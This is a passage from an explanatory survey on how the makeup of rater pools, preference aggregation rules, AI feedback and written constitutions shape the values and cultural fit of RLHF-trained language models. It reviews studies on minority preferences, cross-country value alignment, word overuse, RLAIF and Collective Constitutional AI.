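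The proposed remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety. In theory, the model then reproduces the reward model's preference split exactly, whatever its starting point. But the bonus also encouraged nonsense, and OPT-1.3B's text became unreadable. A revised version applies the bonus only to answers the starting model was already reasonably likely to give. It reduced the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by about 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

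Most of the mismatch remained. The comparison was also with a reward model rather than people, so it can't show whether minorities were better off. If the reward model missed their preferences or the pool underrepresented them, preference matching would reproduce that error.

### When there are more than two answers

Standard training doesn't always favour the majority's first choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair,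 and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, so it averages 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% with C, so it averages 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. B works as a compromise because it is the minority's favourite and the majority's second choice.

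When C is among the options, A's supporters must make up more than two thirds of the pool for A to win, instead of more than half. So a developer can change the effect of a pool's composition by changing which answers raters compare.

A's supporters could also make A win by falsely ranking B last (A, C, B), which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives voters an incentive to do this. The risk is probably small among contractors who don't know how others will vote, but larger on public sites where organised groups can take part.

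### Strong and weak preferences

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, so most users have slightly less to read, but a few miss information they need to afford college.

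The skew towards high-income customers worsens the problem, but a representative pool wouldn't necessarily solve it, because low-income students could still be a minority of the public. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone. They also show that standard training does rank answers correctly by average benefit when people's benefits vary around the average in the same way for every answer. That condition fails when one answer matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

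Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the result can be. They define distortion as the highest average benefit that any model could have provided, divided by the average benefit that the trained model does provide, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get half of what was possible. Each person's benefit *u* from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and people make choices according to their own Bradley–Terry formula:

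$$P(\text{person chooses } A) = \sigma\big(k\,(u_A - u_B)\big)$$

The number *k* describes how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the β used in training.) Suppose *k* is 5. Answer A gives 20% of people a benefit of 1 and the rest nothing. Answer B gives the other 80% a benefit of 0.1 and the first group nothing. A's average benefit is 0.20, and B's is 0.08. The minority chooses A 99.3% of the time, while the majority, which has less at stake, chooses B 62.2% of the time. In a perfectly representative pool, A therefore wins 50.1% of comparisons, which is nearly a tie, even though its average benefit is two and a half times B's.

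Gölz and colleagues extend this example to many answers like B, so that guessing would rarely find A. When each person supplies one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below this value:

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

At a *k* of 5, this is about 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a majority of comparisons, achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF's guarantee is worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with *k* when training has to stay close to the starting model. In the example proving this, raters mostly compare A and B with a popular third answer, so the reward model ranks A and B in the wrong order. The starting model hardly ever gives the third answer, so training has to choose between A and B based on that wrong order. Gölz and colleagues leave open how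 large RLHF's distortion can be when raters see answers in the same proportions as the starting model produces them.

A method with a better worst-case guarantee doesn't always protect a minority better. In the example with three answers, Nash learning would choose A because A beats both other answers 60 to 40, while standard RLHF would choose the compromise, B.

Developers could instead ask people how much they value each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings converges on the average benefit. But people use rating scales differently, as Raj found in PRISM, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate their ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

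### Raising the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) proves that a model trained on a single reward must serve a group with distinctive preferences less well than a model trained for that group alone. The lower bound on this gap is proportional to how distinctive the group is and to the share of raters outside it. For equally distinctive groups, the bound is 1.8 times as high for a group with 10% of the raters as for one with 50% (0.9 divided by 0.5). The makeup of the rater pool therefore matters, but even a group that supplies half the raters faces a gap. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

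Their alternative first groups raters by their choices, without using demographics. It trains several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at every training step, it finds the group with the lowest reward and improves the AI model for that group. This follows the egalitarian principle that a society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off members.

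In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups.

The larger test, with the model Tulu2-7B, allows a comparison between the effect of who gave the ratings and the effect of how they were combined. GPT-4 played the raters in three pairs of groups with different preferences and also judged the trained models. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original by each group's preferred standard, averaged over the three pairs.

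| Training | Larger group's win rate | Smaller group's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, pool of 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Single reward, equal pool | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Balancing the pool raised the smaller group's win rate by 7.5 points, and changing the aggregation rule raised it by another 4.3 points. Balancing helped more than changing the rule in two of the three pairs. In one pair, the reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70.4% to 48.8%, no better than chance, when that group's share of the pool dropped only from half to a third.

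In Ali and colleagues' study, by contrast, switching from all ratings to the majority's changed toxicity more than switching between women's and men's ratings did. The difference between the studies makes sense if Chakraborty and colleagues' simulated groups disagreed much more than real women and men do.

Under MaxMin-RLHF, the larger groups' win rates were only 0.3 to 1.1 points below their best with a single reward and an unequal pool. The test used 50 prompts, each worth about two points, so these losses mean little, and even the smaller groups' gains of 2 to 8 points under MaxMin-RLHF are uncertain.

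A majority would lose more on a question where any gain for one side is a loss for the other. Suppose supporters of A get a benefit of 1 from A and 0 from B, and supporters of B get the reverse. Maximising the lower of the two groups' benefits means giving each answer half the time, whether the groups split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. In the first case, the 60% would see their answer 50% of the time instead of 98.3%. In the second, the 1% would have as much influence as the other 99% combined. It is also hard to tell which group is worst off, because the scores of separately trained reward models have no natural common scale.

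### Giving groups different answers

A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by giving different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that learns a mix of answers suited to each user's groups, such as an age group and a gender. The groups may overlap, and each rater needs to make only one comparison. The method matches Gölz and colleagues' best possible guarantee for every listed group at once.

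Brodkey and colleagues tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into comparisons for training, then used other people's ratings to measure how satisfied six overlapping groups would be. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst. In a second test, an AI model played people with different backgrounds and scored six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?"

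| Method | Coffee | Why the sky is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Different mixes for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, choosing at random served the worst-off group better than learning what the population as a whole preferred. Nash learning raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups, even though the training and test data came from the same population. This supports the claim that a representative rater pool can still produce a result that fails some of its members.

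Random choice did badly on the question about the sky, partly because two of the six answers were wrong and hardly anyone preferred them. Preserving variety helps when people have different tastes but not when some options are bad.

Both tests probably make group differences look larger than usual, because the researchers deliberately included some groups whose preferences differed from the average. They also didn't train a language model in either test. To use the method, a developer would need to know which groups each user belongs to when they ask a question, and on contested questions it could give each group the answers it already wants to hear. Some users might prefer a compromise they dislike to an assistant that guesses their politics from their age.

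### More than one acceptable answer

People whose preferred answer loses a vote can still be satisfied with the winner. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark AI-written answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and allowed them to accept as many as they liked. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts about sensitive or local subjects. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three people. For those prompts, a developer that kept only the most widely accepted answer would discard at least one other that also had majority support.

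Chua and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. They argue that a larger or more diverse sample wouldn't solve the problem if the developer still reduced the ratings to a single winning answer.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern for about 80% of the prompts. The participants' written reasons are more informative. For example, all three accepted a pragmatic answer about the use of Malay in a private company, and two also accepted an answer about language and national identity because it explained the tension between the two concerns.

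The study didn't train a model, and a real reward model learns how large the majority is as well as which answer won. If raters prefer A to B 52% of the time, the two answers get nearly equal rewards. Even at a β of 0.1, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would then give B 31% of the time. Aggregation comes close to picking a single winner only when the majority is larger or β is smaller.

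However, asking people which answers they would accept provides information that forced choices leave out. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. If nearly everyone finds both acceptable, a model that always gives A does little harm. If the other 40% find A unacceptable, the same model fails them. The comparison data would be identical in both cases, and a larger or more diverse pool would not reveal the difference.

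### Views that are missing from the pool

All these methods depend on the judgments the developer collected. Preference matching reproduces the split of opinion among the raters, even if the people the developer didn't recruit would have split differently. MaxMin-RLHF can protect a group only if enough of its members took part to form a recognisable cluster. Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained it on equal numbers from each group, so their results don't show whether it would have helped a group that made up only one in eleven raters.

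A developer who has recruited too few people from a group can give each of them more weight. Suppose a minority makes up 30% of the public but only 5 of a pool's 100 raters. To restore its share, the developer must count each minority rater six times and each of the other 95 about 0.74 times. The weighted pool is then only as statistically precise as about 43 equally weighted people, by a standard formula:

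$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{5 \times 6^2 + 95 \times 0.74^2} \approx 43$$

Here *w* is each rater's weight. The loss of precision may still be worth accepting. If 10% of the minority and 60% of everyone else prefer A, then 45% of the public prefers it. Without weights, expected support for A in the pool is 57.5%, so the pool would wrongly favour A about 94% of the time. Weighting would reduce that to about 17%, compared with 13% for a properly recruited pool of 100.

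More comparisons from the same five people would only repeat their personal tastes. If all five were students, weighting would treat their views as those of the whole minority on every prompt they rated. Brodkey and colleagues' method has a similar limit even when each comparison comes from a different person. The main term in its error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from a group, so the bound is about five times as large for a group that supplies 2% of the comparisons as for one that supplies 50%. Weighting can't correct for the absence of a group that supplies no comparisons.

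## Are models worse fitted to users in other countries?

Some rater pools leave out whole countries. All of Anthropic's raters in 2022 were based in the United States, and reweighting their choices could not show what people in Nigeria or Indonesia would have preferred. If the composition of rater pools matters, people in those countries should find the models less helpful or further from their own views.

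A poor fit could also have causes unrelated to raters. A model may lack information about a country because people there wrote little of its pretraining text. It may also perform poorly in the country's language because few of its training examples were in that language. Bangladeshi raters who judge only English answers, for example, would not improve a model's Bengali.

### Writing with a model's help

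The most direct evidence comes from people using a model for a task. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) studied 118 Indian and American participants writing about subjects chosen to bring out cultural practices and values. Participants were randomly assigned to write with or without AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions raised Americans' productivity more than Indians', so Indians had to put in more effort to get a similar benefit. The suggestions also moved Indians' writing towards Western styles.

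Because people were randomly assigned to receive suggestions or not, the suggestions probably caused the change in style. But the experiment didn't vary the model's training, so it can't show whether raters, pretraining text or something else made the suggestions Western. Some Indian writers may also welcome a Western style, for instance in a letter to an American employer.

People who write in other varieties of English may also get worse answers. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English. Answers to non-standard varieties had 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning content and 9% more comprehension failures than answers to Standard American English.

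These faults may have different causes. A model that misunderstands a phrase has probably seen too little of that variety. Raters could have marked down a condescending answer, and people who speak the variety might notice the condescension more readily. But they could do so only if the training prompts included their variety, so hiring them to judge answers to American prompts might change little.

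PRISM-X suggests that a model trained on ratings from a diverse pool can suit people in many countries fairly well, but it does not suggest the same of a model trained only on Americans' ratings.

### What 15,000 people chose

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found a much bigger mismatch in a survey of users' preferences. The polling company YouGov recruited about 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The study also produced the Community Alignment dataset.

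The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them in a local language, with four answers to choose from. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers illustrate opposite values with a user struggling with a loss, where one answer offers comfort through faith while another says that healing takes time.

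Most of the prompts concerned the World Values Survey's two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues placed each person on both scales based on the answers that person chose. They then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place those answers on the scales.

In every country, people's positions spread widely around the midpoint. All 21 models' answers in English were almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. The models' range covered 41% of people. The other 59% gave answers that were more traditional than the least secular model's, or more concerned with security than the least self-expressive model's.

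The survey probably overstates how much people's values vary. The two scales covered 70% of the prompts, so each participant saw about 14 relevant ones, or seven per scale if the prompts were evenly divided. If people picked at random among the three hand-written answers, their positions on a scale from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some would look traditional or secular by chance. The main analysis also left out every choice of the Llama answer, which removed cases where people liked what a model would normally write.

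Neither problem explains why all the models were on one side of the midpoint when people's choices centred on it. The mismatch also existed within the United States, where many people preferred more traditional answers than the models gave. A developer could therefore improve the model's fit even by recruiting only Americans, provided the recruits had more varied values and the model could learn their preferences.

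Models' answers also varied with the language of the prompt. They were less secular and self-expressive in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi. Differences between the languages' pretraining texts could explain this, although developers may also have used different raters for different languages.

### When raters see four similar answers

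The models' similarity also limits what raters can teach them. Developers usually get the answers that raters compare by sampling several times from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues did this, on average across models, only 15% of sets of four answers contained a traditional one and 30% contained one that emphasised survival. Even a pool of only traditional raters could therefore have chosen a traditional answer for only about 15% of the prompts.

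The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%. The models could evidently produce such answers but rarely did so by default.

Zhang and colleagues used four methods, including SFT and DPO, to try to steer models towards each end of the two scales. All four worked poorly when the training data contained ordinary sets of answers, even PRISM's original ones, which came from 21 models. They all worked substantially better with the deliberately varied sets.

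A company that hires raters in Brazil and India but shows them four secular answers may therefore wrongly conclude that raters' nationality doesn't matter.

### Comparing models with national surveys

Researchers can cover many more countries by giving models questions from national surveys, though this is weaker evidence about users. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions with answers from people in over 100 countries. It compared these answers with those of Anthropic's Claude and found that Claude's were closer to Western opinion.

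In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao and colleagues used ten questions and data from 107 countries to place five of OpenAI's GPT models on a map of the two World Values Survey scales. The models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which the researchers attributed to the training data.

The pattern has recurred in other companies' models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test on 12 models, most of them small or several years old. All ten that answered enough questions fell on the self-expressive side of the map. These included four Chinese models, three of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The Chinese models' lean might be evidence that American or European raters aren't the cause, but Chinese companies may have trained their models on similar English text or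 on Western models' answers, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English.

An individual model's position on such a map is much less certain than the general lean. Nguyen and Ahmad varied the wording and tone of the instructions and repeated the same prompt with different random seeds. In 42% of the 117 usable combinations of model and question, these changes produced more variation than there was between models. A different tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for whether homosexuality is justifiable changed in 25 of 29 rewordings, although most changes were small.

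Newer models can estimate a country's values well when told which country. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models to predict how a population would answer the survey's questions. The table shows how far each model's predictions were, on average, from the latest survey results for 40 countries.

| Model | Distance when the prompt named the country |
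|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 |

When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the distances were between 0.49 and 0.62. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so placing every country at the centre would have been more accurate than using the models' default predictions.

Even when the country was named, the models' accuracy varied widely between countries. The average error was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. Three of the four models also made countries look more self-expressive than they were. On average, the models' predictions best matched surveys that were 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

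The improvement from naming a country shows that a poor default doesn't always mean a lack of knowledge. The models had learned a good deal about national values but didn't apply it without a cue. However, Daryani and colleagues tested only how well models predict survey answers, and predicting how Thais would answer a survey is a different task from giving a Thai user good advice. Their results also don't show which stage of training produced the defaults.

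### Before and after tuning

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) looked for the stage of training at which gaps between countries appear. They compared four chat models with the pretrained models they were built from, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and tested any intermediate versions that developers had released.

One test used transcripts of a game in which a person gives hints about a secret word without saying certain forbidden words. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian, and the researchers kept only games in which the human partner had guessed correctly. A model read the hints and had to name the word. The pretrained models named it correctly only about 5–8% of the time, with almost no difference between the three groups. The table shows how many percentage points two versions of Mistral gained from SFT.

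| Model after SFT | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

All three groups benefited, but Americans benefited most, and the gap between groups grew from about one point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference optimisation then had a much smaller effect. It significantly improved one model's results for American English and had no significant effect on the other model.

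SFT may have revealed a gap that already existed. The pretrained models could hardly play the game, so their scores would barely have reflected a better understanding of American English. The hints may also have differed in more than dialect. If Indian players referred to Indian films or food, a model could understand every sentence and still miss the answer. Most of the gap was present before preference optimisation began, so the raters who compared answers can't have caused most of it.

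Tuning often helped in other languages, even though the developers had intended to build English assistants. Ryan and colleagues tested models in nine languages on two sets of questions about short passages. On the multiple-choice set, performance improved significantly in most languages and became significantly worse in none. On the other set, where models had to extract the answer from the passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr became significantly worse in six of the nine.

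The SFT data probably explain the difference. About 13.1% of Tülu's examples were not in English, apparently by accident, compared with 0.1% of Zephyr's. Only 71 of Tülu's examples and none of Zephyr's were in Bengali, and all four chat models became worse at extracting answers in that language. A developer could correct this by adding more Bengali examples, whatever the raters' nationality.

Raters' views could matter most when models answer opinion questions. Ryan and colleagues took 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely each model's probabilities for the options matched the answers in each country. The table shows how much better Llama 2 matched Americans than people in three other countries, in percentage points.

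| Compared with | Pretrained Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The pretrained model was slightly closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, while the chat model was closer to American opinion. The other chat models shifted similarly. Their match with Germany and Australia, relative to the United States, did not change significantly. These changes in multiple-choice answers are small, and users might not notice them in conversation.

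Of the four models, only Llama 2 Chat was trained on human ratings throughout preference optimisation. Meta did not release the version between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, so Llama 2 Chat's shift could have come from either stage. For the other three, GPT-4 compared the answers. A developer can therefore produce this shift without hiring raters of its own, although OpenAI's raters may have influenced GPT-4's judgments.

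A separate test shows that a national preference in a reward model may not carry over to the chat model. The researchers had Starling's reward model score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. It ranked the United States second. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' opinions.

But the chat model trained with those rewards ranked countries much like the pretrained Mistral and other models derived from it, not like the reward model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts rarely called for judgments about countries, so the reward model's ranking had little effect.

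Ryan and colleagues compared models that developers had already released, so they could not isolate the effect of raters' nationality. A study could isolate it by having Nigerian and American users blind-test two models that differ only in which country's raters judged the answers used in training.

### Did "delve" come from raters' English?

Word counts offer a simpler test. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. It was one of 21 words that had become much more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did.

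In 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that ChatGPT had picked up the word "delve" from the examples and feedback that African workers supplied. He wrote that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. If he was right, raters' origins had changed a model's behaviour in a way that readers noticed.

The available counts of regional English don't support him. Juzek and Ward found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any variety covered by the International Corpus of English. But that corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. All forms of "delve" together appeared about once per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020, so a corpus of this size could easily miss a real difference.

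Ugwuanyi checked a larger collection of news and web text and found "delve into" most often in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in those of Nigeria or Ghana. The collection runs from 2010 to the present, so the comparison may include text that people wrote with ChatGPT. The result also does not rule out a version of the hypothesis that involves Asian raters. Filipinos and Bangladeshis, not Nigerians, were the largest groups in OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT raters.

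Raters may not prefer answers that contain a word even if it is common in their English. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the overused words and one without. Overall, participants slightly preferred the versions without them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, they significantly preferred the version without the words. The researchers suspect that people had already learned to associate "delve" with AI, which OpenAI's earlier raters could not have done.

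In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a larger experiment under conditions closer to those of training. They first compared a pretrained Llama 3.2 model with its tuned version to find words that tuning had made more common. "Nuanced", for instance, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million. They then showed 400 people pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many such words and one with few. About 90% of the participants were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, regions where AI companies often recruit.

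After removing inattentive participants, the researchers had 4,039 choices, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words. Their main test found this significant, but it treated every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. A second analysis accounted for repeated choices by the same people. Its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could plausibly be due to chance.

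If the preference is real, training could amplify it into an obvious pattern in the model's answers. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a model that was equally likely to give either of two answers would in theory learn to give the one preferred 52.4% of the time with a probability above 99%.

The experiment still can't show that the preference is regional. Juzek and Ward excluded abstracts containing "delve" and the other best-known AI words, and they recruited no comparison group from Britain or the United States. They point out that raters tend to be young and that almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so age could explain the preference. Hurried raters anywhere might also treat formal words as a sign of quality. Showing the same pairs to British and American raters would help separate these explanations. If those raters chose the wordier versions just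 as often, moving the work to another country would not change the model's vocabulary.

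## Do AI judges and written rules remove the dependence on raters?

A developer that doubts its raters could instead write rules for how its model should behave and have another model judge answers against them. Researchers call these judgments AI feedback and often call the rules a constitution. This removes many human choices from training, but someone still has to write the rules, and the judging model has its own biases.

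### From a written principle to a trained model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. The researchers started with an assistant trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

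When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the helpful assistant recommended an app. The researchers told it to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and it advised against hacking. They repeated this critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers and the assistant's answers to ordinary prompts.

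In the next stage, an AI judge replaced the human rater. The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and the judge, usually a purely pretrained model, compared them under a randomly chosen principle. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If the judge gave answer A a probability of 70%, the researchers recorded a 70-to-30 preference instead of a simple win. A reward model learned from these labels, and the rest of training proceeded as usual. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

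In another version, the judge reasoned in writing before it chose. Its probabilities were then close to 0% or 100%, and the trained models gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore kept the recorded probabilities between 40% and 60%. When a judge is 99% sure, this limit reduces the reward gap from 4.6 to 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry formula.

People still influenced the result. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, which made up 43% of its data. Human ratings had shaped the assistant that wrote the critiques and revisions, and the same kind of assistant was the judge in the version with written reasoning. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a language model generated the rest. A different rater pool could have changed the model through any of these human contributions.

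Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. It also almost never gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". But the comparison was biased towards AI feedback. Anthropic's instructions had probably led workers to reward evasion when they produced the human labels, but for the final tests it told workers to prefer an explanation to an evasion if both were equally harmless. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a change in what Anthropic wanted, rather than from replacing people with a model.

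### The same answers with AI labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took datasets in which people had chosen between two answers and had the company's PaLM 2 model choose between the same answers. They then trained one small model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. The table shows how human evaluators rated the results.

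| Measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the SFT model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to those of the SFT model | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness is statistically significant, and at about one answer in eight, it is large enough that users could notice it. Replacing human judges with an AI judge can therefore change a model substantially, and in this case the evaluators considered the change an improvement. Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

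The judge agreed with the human label on 78% of pairs of summaries. Human raters agree with one another on 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset, but this comparison favors the judge because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human had been very confident. For conversations, the judge's highest agreement with human labels was about 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness.

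Giving the judge detailed instructions barely changed how often it agreed with people. Compared with a basic prompt that essentially asked which answer was better, they raised agreement by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 points on harmlessness, and lowered it by 0.2 points on helpfulness. The judge may have relied mostly on standards it had already learned, but this evidence is indirect, because instructions could change many labels without changing how many match people's choices.

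Summaries of Reddit posts being equally popular also doesn't show that human and AI judges would agree about contested questions. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o came close to people's average ranking but usually misidentified an individual's favourite. Lee and colleagues warn that an AI judge's biases could enter its labels and that training could then amplify them.

### What developers use now

Developers have since extended AI feedback well beyond preference labels. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they use it to replace or supplement human ratings, to evaluate finished models, and to score answers against a rubric (a list of criteria) when there is no correct answer to check against.

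In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants, whereas its earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers, so the text can affect both SFT and preference optimisation. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. When OpenAI released the first version in 2024, it planned to use it as guidelines for the researchers and human raters who work on RLHF, so a written specification can be used to direct people as well as to replace them.

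Anthropic also still has workers choose between answers, so human ratings haven't disappeared. Bai and colleagues published exact numbers of human and AI labels in 2022, but recent papers from Anthropic and OpenAI give no such figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a change of raters could still affect these companies' models, or which AI models' judgments have replaced those of human raters.

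### A constitution from a thousand Americans

If written rules replace raters' choices, a model's behavior may depend on who writes the rules, as it once depended on who the raters were. Bai and colleagues said they chose their 16 principles in an ad hoc way and recommended that a larger group redevelop them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but the recruitment company couldn't balance it by race. The researchers also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

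Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement *s* by multiplying the share of each group *g* that agreed with it:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

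They kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74 and is included. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree, it scores 0.57 and is left out, although about 83% of all participants agree with it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule reduces this problem for a minority large enough to form its own voting group, but a smaller minority can still lose every vote. The rule also tends to exclude statements on which the two groups disagree, so the resulting constitution gives little guidance on many of the questions where it matters most who decides.

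Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, and the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
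| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

A model with a 22-point Elo lead is expected to win about 53% of comparisons with the other model. That difference was only just significant, and its direction is uncertain because the measure is harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table.

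The model trained on the public's constitution scored lower for social bias in all nine categories tested, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The test questions lack the information needed to answer them, and the score measures how often the model falls back on a stereotype. A model that had learned to be impartial might do well simply because it more readily declines to guess. Only one model was trained on each constitution, so it is also hard to know how much of the difference would recur if training were repeated.

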